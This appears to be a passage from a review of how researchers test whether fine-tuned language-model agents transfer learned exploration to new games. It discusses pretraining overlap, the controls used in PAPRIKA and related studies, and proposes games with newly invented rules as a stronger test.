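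Pretraining seems to affect which skills transfer. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of training environments, reports strong transfer in mathematics, code and science, and attributes it to the large amount of such material in pretraining text. It reports minimal benefit in abstract logic, which is less common in that text.

The fine-tuned model and its starting model had the same pretraining, so the fine-tuned model's improvement on the bandit task must come from fine-tuning. This improvement is transfer of learned exploration only if the model learned a strategy in other games and applied it to the bandit. Fine-tuning on those games may instead have led the model to use what it had already learned about bandits in pretraining.

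PAPRIKA's other controls address different kinds of overlap. Tajwar and colleagues used separate secret topics for training and testing, and also tested the model on topics from an older benchmark that appeared in neither set. This prevents the model from memorising the answers during fine-tuning, but it does not make the game new. They also fine-tuned the starting model on 100,000 ordinary conversations to test whether practice with long exchanges was enough. That model did worse on every group, which they suggest may be because it had collapsed. If so, the control cannot show what a model that had not collapsed would have learned from such practice.

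Earlier fine-tuning can cause the same problem. Liu, Guan and colleagues started with a model that had almost no success in WebShop or SciWorld, so there was little performance for later training to preserve or damage. They therefore gave it some WebShop training first and, for some experiments, expert demonstrations from SciWorld. The environments they call unseen were absent from the main stage of training, but the model had sometimes been trained on them earlier.

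Previous training can also suppress exploration. Engländer and colleagues gave a model a file-editing tool that it had never used in their fine-tuning. The model completed more repairs, but when it saw a planted solution, it was 14 to 48 per cent less likely to use it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned habits for such tools in pretraining and followed them instead of exploring.

A stronger control would use games with newly invented rules, which the agent could not have read about. The altered versions of ALFWorld are a small step towards this, because an agent that relies on memory will look in the wrong place or try an action that no longer works. However, the tasks are still household chores, and the agents had trained on the original version. Researchers could go further by inventing pairs of games that look different but require the same search, and pairs that look alike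 but require different searches. An agent that has learned how to search should do better on the first kind of pair, while one that relies on familiar descriptions should do better on the second.
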